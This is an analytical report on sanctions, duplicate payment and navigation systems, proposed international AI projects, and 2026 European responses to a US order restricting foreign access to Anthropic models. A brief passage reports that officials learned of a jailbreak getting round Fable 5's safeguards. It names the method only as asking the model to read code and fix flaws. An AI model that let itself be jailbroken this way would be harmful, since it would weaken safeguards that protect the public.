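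Clayton and colleagues think that the United States under Trump and China under Xi have become less committed to the old rules, and that this helps explain why so many governments are now trying to reduce their dependence. US allies are among them. In January 2026 Piero Cipollone, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, said Europe needed a payment system "totally under our control" and that the planned digital euro would provide one, according to Reuters.

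### The last tenth of the market

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power the United States and China have over other countries. Using 2019 trade and production data, they calculate how much profit firms in each country would lose if either one cut them off and they switched to the best available substitutes. China's power comes almost entirely from goods. Finance is an important source of American power, especially when allies such as Britain, Japan and the euro countries join in. This group often controls more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country buys from abroad.

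In this range, small changes in control matter a great deal. Let *ω* be the share of a country's foreign financial services that the hegemon and its allies control, and *σ* a measure of how easily one supplier can replace another. Losing them multiplies the cost of foreign financial services by

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

Clayton and colleagues set *σ* at 1.78 for finance, where substitutes are poor, and at 6 for goods, which are much easier to replace. In finance, losing access to the hegemon's group raises the cost about 19-fold if the group controls 90% of the supply and about 8-fold if it controls 80%. For goods, losing 90% of the supply raises the cost by only about 60%.

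They conclude that a drop in control from 90% to 80% would mean an "enormous loss of power". A rival supplier with a tenth of the market might be enough to let a small or medium-sized country resist much of the pressure. That may be too strong, because a country also has financial services of its own, and in the simplest version of their formula the power from finance falls by 30% when control drops from 90% to 80%. A drop from 99% to 90% would halve it. A small rival can take away a substantial part of the power to exclude, but most of it would remain.

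The estimates are based on the assumption that a country can't build a new system after it has been cut off, which is realistic for satellites and clearing systems. But they depend heavily on *σ*, which economists find hard to measure.

### Leaving the dollar for the euro

McDowell's evidence in *Bucking the Buck* comes from case studies and statistical comparisons of countries. A review by Niazi (2024) quotes his modest main claim that sanctions provoke policies against the dollar and, "in some cases, correlate with de-dollarisation". One chapter, *The Anti-Dollar Gold Rush* (McDowell, 2023), reports that gold reserves grew faster in states that were under American sanctions or at high risk of them. Gold can protect a government's savings from sanctions, but it is awkward to use for buying imports. China, Russia and Turkey account for most of the gold that central banks have bought since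 2008, and most other buyers do not seem to have moved away from the dollar.

Garofalo and colleagues have stronger evidence of cause and effect, from the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. The sanctions barred some large Russian companies from new Western credit and applied equally to dollars and euros. Foreign banks could still lend to most Russian firms, yet between 2014 and 2021 the dollar's share of these banks' claims on Russia fell from 65% to 25%, while the euro's rose from 20% to 45%.

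The increase in euro lending went entirely to firms that were not under sanctions, so sanctioned companies were not using the euro to escape them. Data on banks in Britain show that lenders based in the sanctioning countries cut their claims on Russia by about half compared with other lenders, but both groups moved from dollars to euros. Dollar loans to Russian borrowers also became about half a percentage point more expensive than similar euro loans.

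Garofalo and colleagues attribute the difference to the American banks that clear dollar payments. These banks can be punished for handling a forbidden payment even unknowingly, so they may refuse a doubtful one. A bank in Asia that lent dollars to a Russian firm therefore had to worry that the repayment would never arrive.

By one estimate, the United States and its allies controlled nearly all foreign bank claims on Russia before 2014, either through their own banks or through the use of the dollar. By the end of 2021 they controlled about 74%. The decline supports the view that coercion drives users away, but SPFS and CIPS had little to do with it. Borrowers and lenders turned to the euro, which already had a large network and whose governments went on to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022. The shift weakened Washington's ability to act alone much more than its ability to act with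 Europe.

### What sanctioned banks lost

The sanctions imposed between 2021 and 2025 were a harder test. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) uses records of which banks hold accounts with each other, and in what currencies, to compare sanctioned banks with other banks in the same countries. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, summarises the main results.

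After the United States sanctioned them, the share of targeted banks with a correspondent for dollar payments fell from 87% to 28%. For euro payments, the share fell from 85% to 22%. Banks that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. Sanctioned banks also lost correspondents in yuan and, to a lesser extent, in roubles, and a duplicate system cannot help them much if the other banks on it are afraid to deal with them.

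In Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, where sanctions had expanded sharply, banks that were not under sanctions also lost dollar, euro and pound connections because foreign banks grew wary of the whole country. They therefore did not simply take over the sanctioned banks' business. In a later paper on whether to coerce firms or governments, Clayton and colleagues offer one explanation for why such pressure works so well. They argue that a bank deciding whether to give in considers only its own losses, not everyone else's.

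The unsanctioned banks in these four countries turned to the yuan. In 2021 the shortest route from a bank in Belarus to a bank abroad ran through the dollar or euro in more than 80% of cases, and almost never through the yuan. By 2025 the dollar and euro together accounted for less than half of these routes, and the yuan for about 20%. These figures don't measure how much money moved along the routes.

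Elsewhere in the developing world, little changed. The yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point, and the shares of the dollar and euro were stable. About 90% of banks there that listed any correspondents had one for dollars, compared with 34% for yuan. Ballis (2025) models how sanctions and network effects move payments to new systems, and expects more fragmentation, citing Russia, Saudi Arabia, India and Argentina. Matvos and Neiman's broader data suggest that countries rarely leave before sanctions reach them. But those data stop in 2025, so they do not cover the surge in CIPS traffic during the Iran war.

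Even a small shift can matter to the United States if it happens among the countries Washington most wants to punish. Steil expects the growth of yuan payments outside SWIFT to make the dollar less useful as a sanctions tool.

### The duplicates compared

Building a duplicate takes so long that the threat that prompted it may have passed by the time the system works. The three global navigation systems took between 17 and 27 years, and their owners remained exposed for most of that time. Payment systems were much quicker to build but slower to attract foreign users. In the table, the years run from the official start or first proposal, and the user figures for navigation are mostly counts of devices that can receive the signal.

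| System | Trigger | Years to full service | Cost | Users | What the controller of the original can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Russia) | Cold War military rivalry | 19, then rebuilt by about 2012 | $4.7bn for 2001–2011 alone | Almost 12 million vehicles with emergency-call devices | Deny Russian forces satellite navigation by blocking GPS alone |
| BeiDou (China) | Military dependence on GPS; later the 1996 Taiwan crisis | 26 or 27 | About $9bn | 70% of phones in China in 2020 | Deny Chinese forces satellite navigation by blocking GPS alone |
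| Galileo (EU) | American refusal to share control of GPS | 17 to first services | About €13bn by 2020, probably including EGNOS | Over 95% of smartphones | Leave Europeans without an alternative if it degrades GPS or charges for it |
| NavIC (India) | Reported refusal of GPS data in 1999 | 10 to seven satellites in orbit | About $300m budgeted | Indian commercial vehicles and some phones | Very little, since only four satellites provided positions in 2025 |
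| SPFS (Russia) | Talk of a SWIFT cutoff in 2014 | 9 to compulsory domestic use | Not available | 573 members | Stop messages between Russian banks by closing SWIFT to them |
| Mir (Russia) | Visa and Mastercard suspensions in 2014 | Under 2 to first cards | Not available | Most bank cards in Russia | Stop card payments inside Russia |
| CIPS (China) | Wider use of the yuan; later, fear of sanctions | Opened in 2015 | Not available | 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants | Stop payments between direct participants by closing SWIFT to China |
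| INSTEX (Europe and Iran) | Restored American sanctions in 2018 | Closed after 4 | Not available | One known transaction | Nothing changed |

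## 2023 to early 2026: what proposals for a joint AI project say about national programs

Russia and China had no say in how the United States ran GPS, but the members of a joint AI project would help write its rules. Many would want to know whether they could keep developing advanced AI at home. Researchers have proposed several joint projects since 2023. Some would ban national programs almost entirely, and others would not restrict them at all.

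Most of the bans depend on how much computation goes into training a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Governments can monitor computation more easily than data or ideas because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

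### Bans above a threshold

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest ban, under which one highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) They suggested limiting training everywhere else to 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations), about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so no member country could have trained a model like GPT-4 at home. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical images, would be exempt.

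Enforcement would start with cloud-computing companies, which rent out the data centres where most AI firms train their models. Each member government would order the companies on its territory to block training runs above the limit. These companies already record how much computation their customers use. Members would also verify one another's enforcement, possibly by inspecting data centres. Later they would track advanced chips and refuse to export them, or the designs and equipment for making them, to states that had stayed out or broken the rules. Cloud companies could enforce the limit on private firms, but a government with its own data centres would have to enforce it on itself. Inspections by other members would matter most in those data centres, and the proposal deals with them in a footnote.

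Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly partly because dangerous abilities can appear during training, before anyone can audit the model. Competition also favours unsafe systems, since safer ones may cost more or do less. If MAGIC could not show that its models were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which would be hard to justify if others were racing ahead. Because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation, the limit on training computation would also have to fall over time. Members would therefore gradually lose more of their freedom to train models.

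Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains a softer ban. He bases the project on Intelsat, and its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. In his summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs, meaning those for the most advanced models, outside the project. But under his draft treaty, a member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's total, if the project approved the run and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Members could train any model below that limit.

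The condition about research reflects MacAskill's main worry, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. He thinks a project with at least a short monopoly could slow down at that point, and that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. In an online discussion of Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat, a commenter suggested another rule, under which members could allow frontier development at home only with strong protection against theft, and argued that joining would remove a country's incentive to build frontier AI itself.

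### Who could grant an exception

MacAskill's treaty gives the United States 52% of the project's shares, which also determine votes. The other eight founders together hold 15%, and countries in good standing, including non-members that follow the rules, hold 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

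Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, but approving a member's own training run is not one of them. The proposal as drafted would let the United States approve American runs outside the project and refuse everyone else's. The United States could probably also raise the FLOP limit by itself. Enforcement does need two thirds, but the other shares total only 48%, so the United States could block it.

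The United States might even reach two thirds of the votes alone. If companies bought all the shares on sale, which make up 23% of the total, only the remaining 77% would carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of them. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), a safeguard missing from the treaty text, probably by mistake.

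He also relies on physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would not prevent a separate American program that the United States had voted to allow.

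### Payments to states that stop

MacAskill also wants to restrain countries that never join. A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. It would then get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all trade related to AI.

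Most countries would get a modest share of the profits. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries, and the other half by population. If 160 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would get about 0.08% of profits, or $81 million for every $100 billion. Access to the models and the promise about sovereignty would probably matter more to most governments. But the treaty lists the right to buy advanced chips only as a benefit of membership, so a country that followed the rules without joining could still be unable to build much AI of its own.

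### Controlling the chips

Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would avoid a ban and bring together the American government, its allies and leading companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs and the United States leads. The partners would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. Then they would build a computing cluster, train one frontier model on it and decide whether to pay for a larger one.

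National and private programs could continue through these early phases. If the project went well, it would gradually absorb them. Chip makers would sell their newest products to the project first, and might eventually sell them to no one else for a set period. Once the project moved to a newer generation, it could sell or transfer the old chips to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries. National programs could then train smaller models or adapt the project's own, but they would always be at least a generation behind.

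Belfield thinks pooling chips, money and talent would give the allies a clear lead, so they would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. He also expects costs to partly serve the purpose of a ban on separate national projects. He estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a member spending that much on a joint project would struggle to hide a second data centre of similar size.

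He leaves open whether the project should replace or complement public computing programs such as the EU's EuroHPC, which shares supercomputers among European countries. If the two ran side by side, a member could keep its own engineers and data centres at work until the project absorbed them. Under MAGIC, a member would have to give up its advanced programs when it joined.

### The case for several programs

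*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which Belfield co-wrote, presents arguments for a single project without endorsing it. Every additional frontier developer might need costly protection against accidents and theft, so protecting one project could be more efficient than protecting several. If a member were worried about the next stage, a single project could also pause while its members dealt with the problem.

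They add in a footnote that the efficiency argument may not hold, because several institutions could make parallel "bets" on safety and security, innovate faster and share some of the results. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories inside MAGIC, each with its own scientific direction. Belfield also worries that a single project might impose one approach to training on everybody. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an oppressive government could use a single organization to monopolize AI.

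Suppose each of three programs has a 30% chance of finding a way to make advanced AI safe and a 10% chance of having a dangerous model stolen. If these chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one program finds a solution and a 27% chance that at least one has a model stolen. A single project with the same security would have only a 10% chance of theft. To match the three programs, it would also need at least a 66% chance of finding a solution, and it might reach that with three times the money and staff.

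The example suggests letting members keep their own safety research, since one success could help everyone if the members who found it shared it. It gives less support to letting each member train the most powerful models, because the theft of a single model could be enough to cause harm. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between a joint laboratory for safety research and one that trains frontier models, and only the second has much need for an exclusivity rule.

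### A joint project as the duplicate

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues at universities and research institutes in several countries, addresses countries that are already outside the lead in AI. It calls them "AI bridge powers", which it describes as states with good researchers and some computing power that could not stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. If a state relies on American or Chinese models, the models' owners could copy its data, degrade its service or cut it off. The paper cites Farrell and Newman, who described the same risks in banking.

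The bridge powers' project would duplicate American and Chinese AI systems to protect its members against exclusion from them. Abecassis and colleagues compare the project with three alternatives. Buying access to foreign models is cheap but leaves a state open to being cut off. Freely released models reduce that risk, but they lag behind the best models, and governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. National companies would give a state only partial independence, and countries would pay to duplicate one another's infrastructure.

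Proposals for a joint AI project give cost as the main reason to pool resources. They project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. That is more than the EU spent on Galileo up to 2020, and a country would need to keep buying new clusters to stay at the frontier. They argue that no bridge power could sustain a full program alone without something like a wartime economy. The joint project could also depend on exports controlled by a rival, because the proposals assume that members will keep buying chips from American companies. They acknowledge that ending this dependence would require a parallel investment in chip making.

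The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues contains no exclusivity rule. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff in different amounts, and some might join only as research partners. National companies would adapt the shared models for particular uses. Abecassis and colleagues do not seem to expect members to compete with the project at the frontier, which they consider unaffordable. The project would add another frontier developer, which they hope would encourage others to behave responsibly, but stopping a race is not its main purpose.

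MacAskill writes that American allies could threaten to build a similar project, an "Airbus for AGI" named after the European aircraft maker, unless Washington shared control. They might also threaten to cut corners on safety or sell their models to China. He thinks building such a program would be realistic only if AGI were still some way off. But he adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little. Belfield also sees an allied project without the United States as a source of leverage, but a poor second choice. Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers and cheap French or Canadian electricity could make it competitive. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and he doubts that Britain or France would defend them instead.

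### Leaving and expulsion

Belfield says the most about leaving. In his proposal, the United States would make the decisions, while its partners would have a voice and could withdraw at any time. He expects the risk of withdrawal to keep Washington attentive to their views, but he does not explain whether a departing member would get its money back or keep the models and chips it had received. The threat of withdrawal would also weaken as the project succeeded, because once the newest chips went only to the project, a departing member would have no obvious way to build a frontier program of its own.

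Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside and propose no terms for withdrawal. MacAskill's proposed treaty has none either, and no rule on whether a departing founder would keep its part of the weights and its access to the shutdown switches. The blueprint for bridge powers guarantees members access to its models but does not cover what happens when a country leaves. The effect of leaving would depend largely on how the project shared its models. A country with its own licensed copy could presumably keep running it for a while, but one that used a central service could lose access the same day.

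International law partly fills these gaps for projects founded by treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of agreements that cap training computation, Finke (2026) quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the convention, a state can leave a treaty on the terms it contains or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, the state cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A member of MacAskill's project might therefore have no clear legal way to leave until permanent arrangements replaced the first treaty, which he wants to happen within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat's members lifted its ban on regional systems when permanent arrangements replaced its first agreement.

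Finke recommends that agreements allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, such as a state outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up. He proposes four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, requires 12 months. The longer period is meant to slow withdrawal, because one country might leave to race and others might follow. The paper also suggests building locks into all new AI chips so that they need continuing approval from several countries. If one of those countries withdrew, the others could disable its chips by refusing approval.

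Such locks could also be used against a member that had not chosen to leave. None of the proposed joint projects has a procedure for expelling a member or protecting one from expulsion. MAGIC's members could withhold chips from a signatory that broke the rules. In MacAskill's project, the United States could block any two-thirds vote to punish it, and might be able to punish another member on its own.

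## April to December 2026: access to AI models is restricted and national programs multiply

In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues warned that a state relying on American AI models could lose access to them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut foreign users off from its two most advanced models. Politicians in Europe and elsewhere called for their own AI systems, and in December seven European governments announced a joint laboratory. But governments had started most of their AI programs before the order, and many of those programs run on American chips.

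### Europe waits for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at hacking that it threatened cybersecurity worldwide. The company gave a preview to a small group, mostly American firms such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix flaws in their software before any wider release. Large American banks got the model, but European banks, many of which depend on ageing software, could not test their defences against it.

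The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to the model and met Anthropic four or five times, but still did not have it by 11 May, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. It is unclear how far this was Anthropic's own choice, because the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that the company wanted only the best outside testers and was trying to avoid leaks and bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office an "unknown quantity" and said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record.

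Unlike the Iranian banks that SWIFT disconnected, EU bodies lost no service, because they had never had access to Mythos. They could also turn to OpenAI, which a few days earlier had begun sharing its cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so having a second supplier would not help if the US government barred both from selling to Europe.

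### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the government's letter, an export control directive, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The directive required the company to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

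The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and officials had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

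The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. It said this was necessary to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not quickly identify which users were foreign. Similarly, Selective Availability degraded GPS for American civilians as well as foreigners.

AI companies may also learn to exclude people more precisely. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. With such checks, a later order would no longer hurt American customers, so Washington would have less reason to hesitate to issue one.

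Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres : l'UE lance son IA open-source maison* (2026) reports that the shutdown was temporary and that OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages at the White House's request. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, so foreign customers temporarily lost access to the best models but not to AI as a whole.

Even so, the reaction was strong. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, who said that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it. In the insurance calculation,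 the order raised governments' estimates of the probability of exclusion. They learned much less about how large the loss would be, because the shutdown was short and other models could do much of the same work.

### Most programs came first

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps the fullest public count of national AI programs. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes projects from countries other than the United States and China that a government ties to national strategic interests and backs with substantial public investment in computing, models or data.

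CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU by the end of June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026 and 51 in the half-year before, so at least 143 began before 2026. The count closed 18 days after the order. If the 41 new projects were spread evenly over the half-year, about four came after the order, and governments could hardly have planned those from scratch in under three weeks.

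The number of new projects also fell, from 51 in one half-year to 41 in the next. The drop may not mean much, because the total depends partly on how thoroughly CNAS searches. Its first edition, published in April, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The total has since grown by 45, more than the 41 projects launched in the whole half-year, so CNAS must have added older projects it had missed.

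Fear of exclusion was already driving some of these programs before June. CNAS reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign providers. According to Chatham House, a Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 about the country's control over its data. Chatham House also describes growing concern among American allies about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the companies store it abroad.

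The European Commission published the EU's main measures, a "technological sovereignty" package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission set a target of €422 billion ($490 billion) in investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and software, and wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It had not decided where the money would come from, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had watered it down under American pressure.

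On 19 June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build EUROPA, an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The consortium gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the Commission had opened the contest in February, though the timing of the decision made it look like a reply to Washington. Clubic wrote that panic over American restrictions had sped up the decision.

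The EU's plan for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models, is older still. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, and the Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. The plan now offers up to €10 billion of public funding, which the Commission hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU itself can pay at most €500 million for each of four sites and €1 billion for each of three larger ones, or €5 billion in all, so the 18 participating governments would have to provide the other €5 billion. The awards are due in early 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026).

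Warso argues in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026) that the Commission habitually announces large sums by repackaging money it has already committed. In April 2026 it presented €1 billion for AI as a milestone, although in 2018 it had already set a goal of investing at least that much every year. Of the €200 billion announced in February 2025, private investors had pledged €150 billion, and some of that might have gone into European AI anyway.

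### What the programs cost, and who supplies them

Many governments have announced AI programs, but a few countries account for most of the investment. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of publicly disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and 40% of the countries in the report have only one project. The totals combine plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they probably overstate what governments have built.

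The programs vary enormously in size. CNAS gives details of all those below except the German contest, which comes from dpa's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

| Program | Country | Announced | Cost | Foreign suppliers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | November 2025 | $3.54 billion | Oracle, Nvidia, Deloitte |
| Next Frontier AI contest | Germany | April 2026 | €125 million | None |
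| 1HealthAI data centre | Spain | October 2025 | $97.1 million | None |
| Adastra2 supercomputer | France | November 2024 | €25 million | AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
| African Compute Initiative | South Africa | March 2026 | About $4.2 million | None |
| A.X K1 language model | South Korea | December 2025 | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

Abu Dhabi's cloud is the most expensive program in the table and one of the least independent. It keeps government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. If the United States ordered Oracle to stop, Abu Dhabi could lose the service much as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. Because the state does not control the cloud, it is hard to call it a duplicate system.

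Many other programs have the same weakness. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS concludes that a government building a data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, though some of those governments may not have named their suppliers.

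A country that depends on foreign AI models can be cut off faster than one that depends on foreign chips. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, so the company could cut them off within hours. Chips that a country already owns would keep working after an American export ban, though the country could not replace or add to them. Russia has been in this position since Western sanctions stopped the supply of parts for GLONASS, and its satellites have kept working for years. AI hardware goes out of date much faster than satellites, so a country under a chip ban would soon fall behind.

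Countries can keep access to AI models more easily than to chips. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and a government that has downloaded them can run the model on its own computers whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Almost none used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries now do, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The United States or China could still stop new releases.

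Another 21 projects have trained models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of them are far behind the best models. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the weights a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

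According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. But most of the world's computing power for AI is still in the United States and China.

### Seven governments and one laboratory

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a summit in Paris on 2 December, with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment. Some reports call it the European Future AI Lab, after the laboratory it will set up.

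The organizers put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of this is not cash. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The founding partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The announcement did not include the amount either company would pay or the share of the total that would reach the laboratory.

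The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) each year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. South Korea trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, on at most 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours. With the contribution, EFAI could repeat that run more than 35 times a year. However, each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have at least 100,000 chips.

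EFAI is therefore much too small to compete with the leading American companies at training large models. Its first-phase resources are about a twentieth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading computing cluster to cost in 2028. In comments on a plan for a similar non-profit, the Centre for Future Generations cited estimates that from 2027 only organizations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models.

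The laboratory's planned research suits its budget better. It will work on new training methods, simulation, tools for scientific research, and models that predict how an action changes a physical scene. The founders want to fund work that is too large for a university team and too far from the market for most investors. They promise open science but also hope to create companies, and they have not decided who may reuse the results.

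Control of EFAI will be split between a consortium and a laboratory. The governments are setting up the consortium to pool computing capacity, and other states can join it. It will hold shares in the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide up the computing time. The laboratory is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The governments will contribute time on existing public computers, so each will presumably keep its own machines and could use them for something else if it left.

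The members have not stopped their national programs, and no account of the launch mentions a rule requiring them to. EFAI is meant to let European scientists and firms share resources instead of building everything separately in each country, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. But Germany has two other programs that overlap with EFAI. One is the €125 million contest in the table, which funds up to ten European teams to develop new kinds of AI and more efficient training methods, much the same work as EFAI's. The German agency that runs it hopes the funding will enable the teams to raise at least €1 billion more from investors by mid-2028. The other is a deal with Nvidia, announced in October, to bring more of its chips to Germany, reportedly for several hundred million euros.

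The seven founders are also among the 19 EU countries that signed a manifesto in September for a federated network of AI services, coordinated by Germany, according to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*. The project focuses on AI for industry, with member states paying for work from research up to first industrial use. At the Paris summit, eight large companies, including Airbus, Mistral and Siemens, announced their own AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). European governments therefore have several joint projects and can move money between them.

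EFAI is closer to the blueprint for bridge powers than to MAGIC or MacAskill's project, because its members are trying to catch up with other countries rather than restrain one another. An exclusivity rule would make little sense for a laboratory this size, since a member that also ran its own program might waste money but would not start a race at the frontier.

### Build or bargain

Governments that fear exclusion could try to secure better access to foreign models instead of building their own. CNAS argues that full independence in AI is impossible even for the United States, which relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad. Each country must therefore choose which dependencies to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "partial sovereignty" and says countries have always built their AI systems this way.

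How much a country should build depends on how much it would lose by using a weaker model. Wachter questions whether Europe should pay for an all-out race if its models are only a few percentage points behind, and favours smaller, more efficient ones. She is probably right for translation or office work, where running a freely available model on domestic computers is a cheap way to avoid most of the loss, like the ground fallback for satellite navigation. Cybersecurity is a harder case because a bank may have to defend itself against an attacker with a better model. European banks originally wanted Mythos because of its hacking ability.

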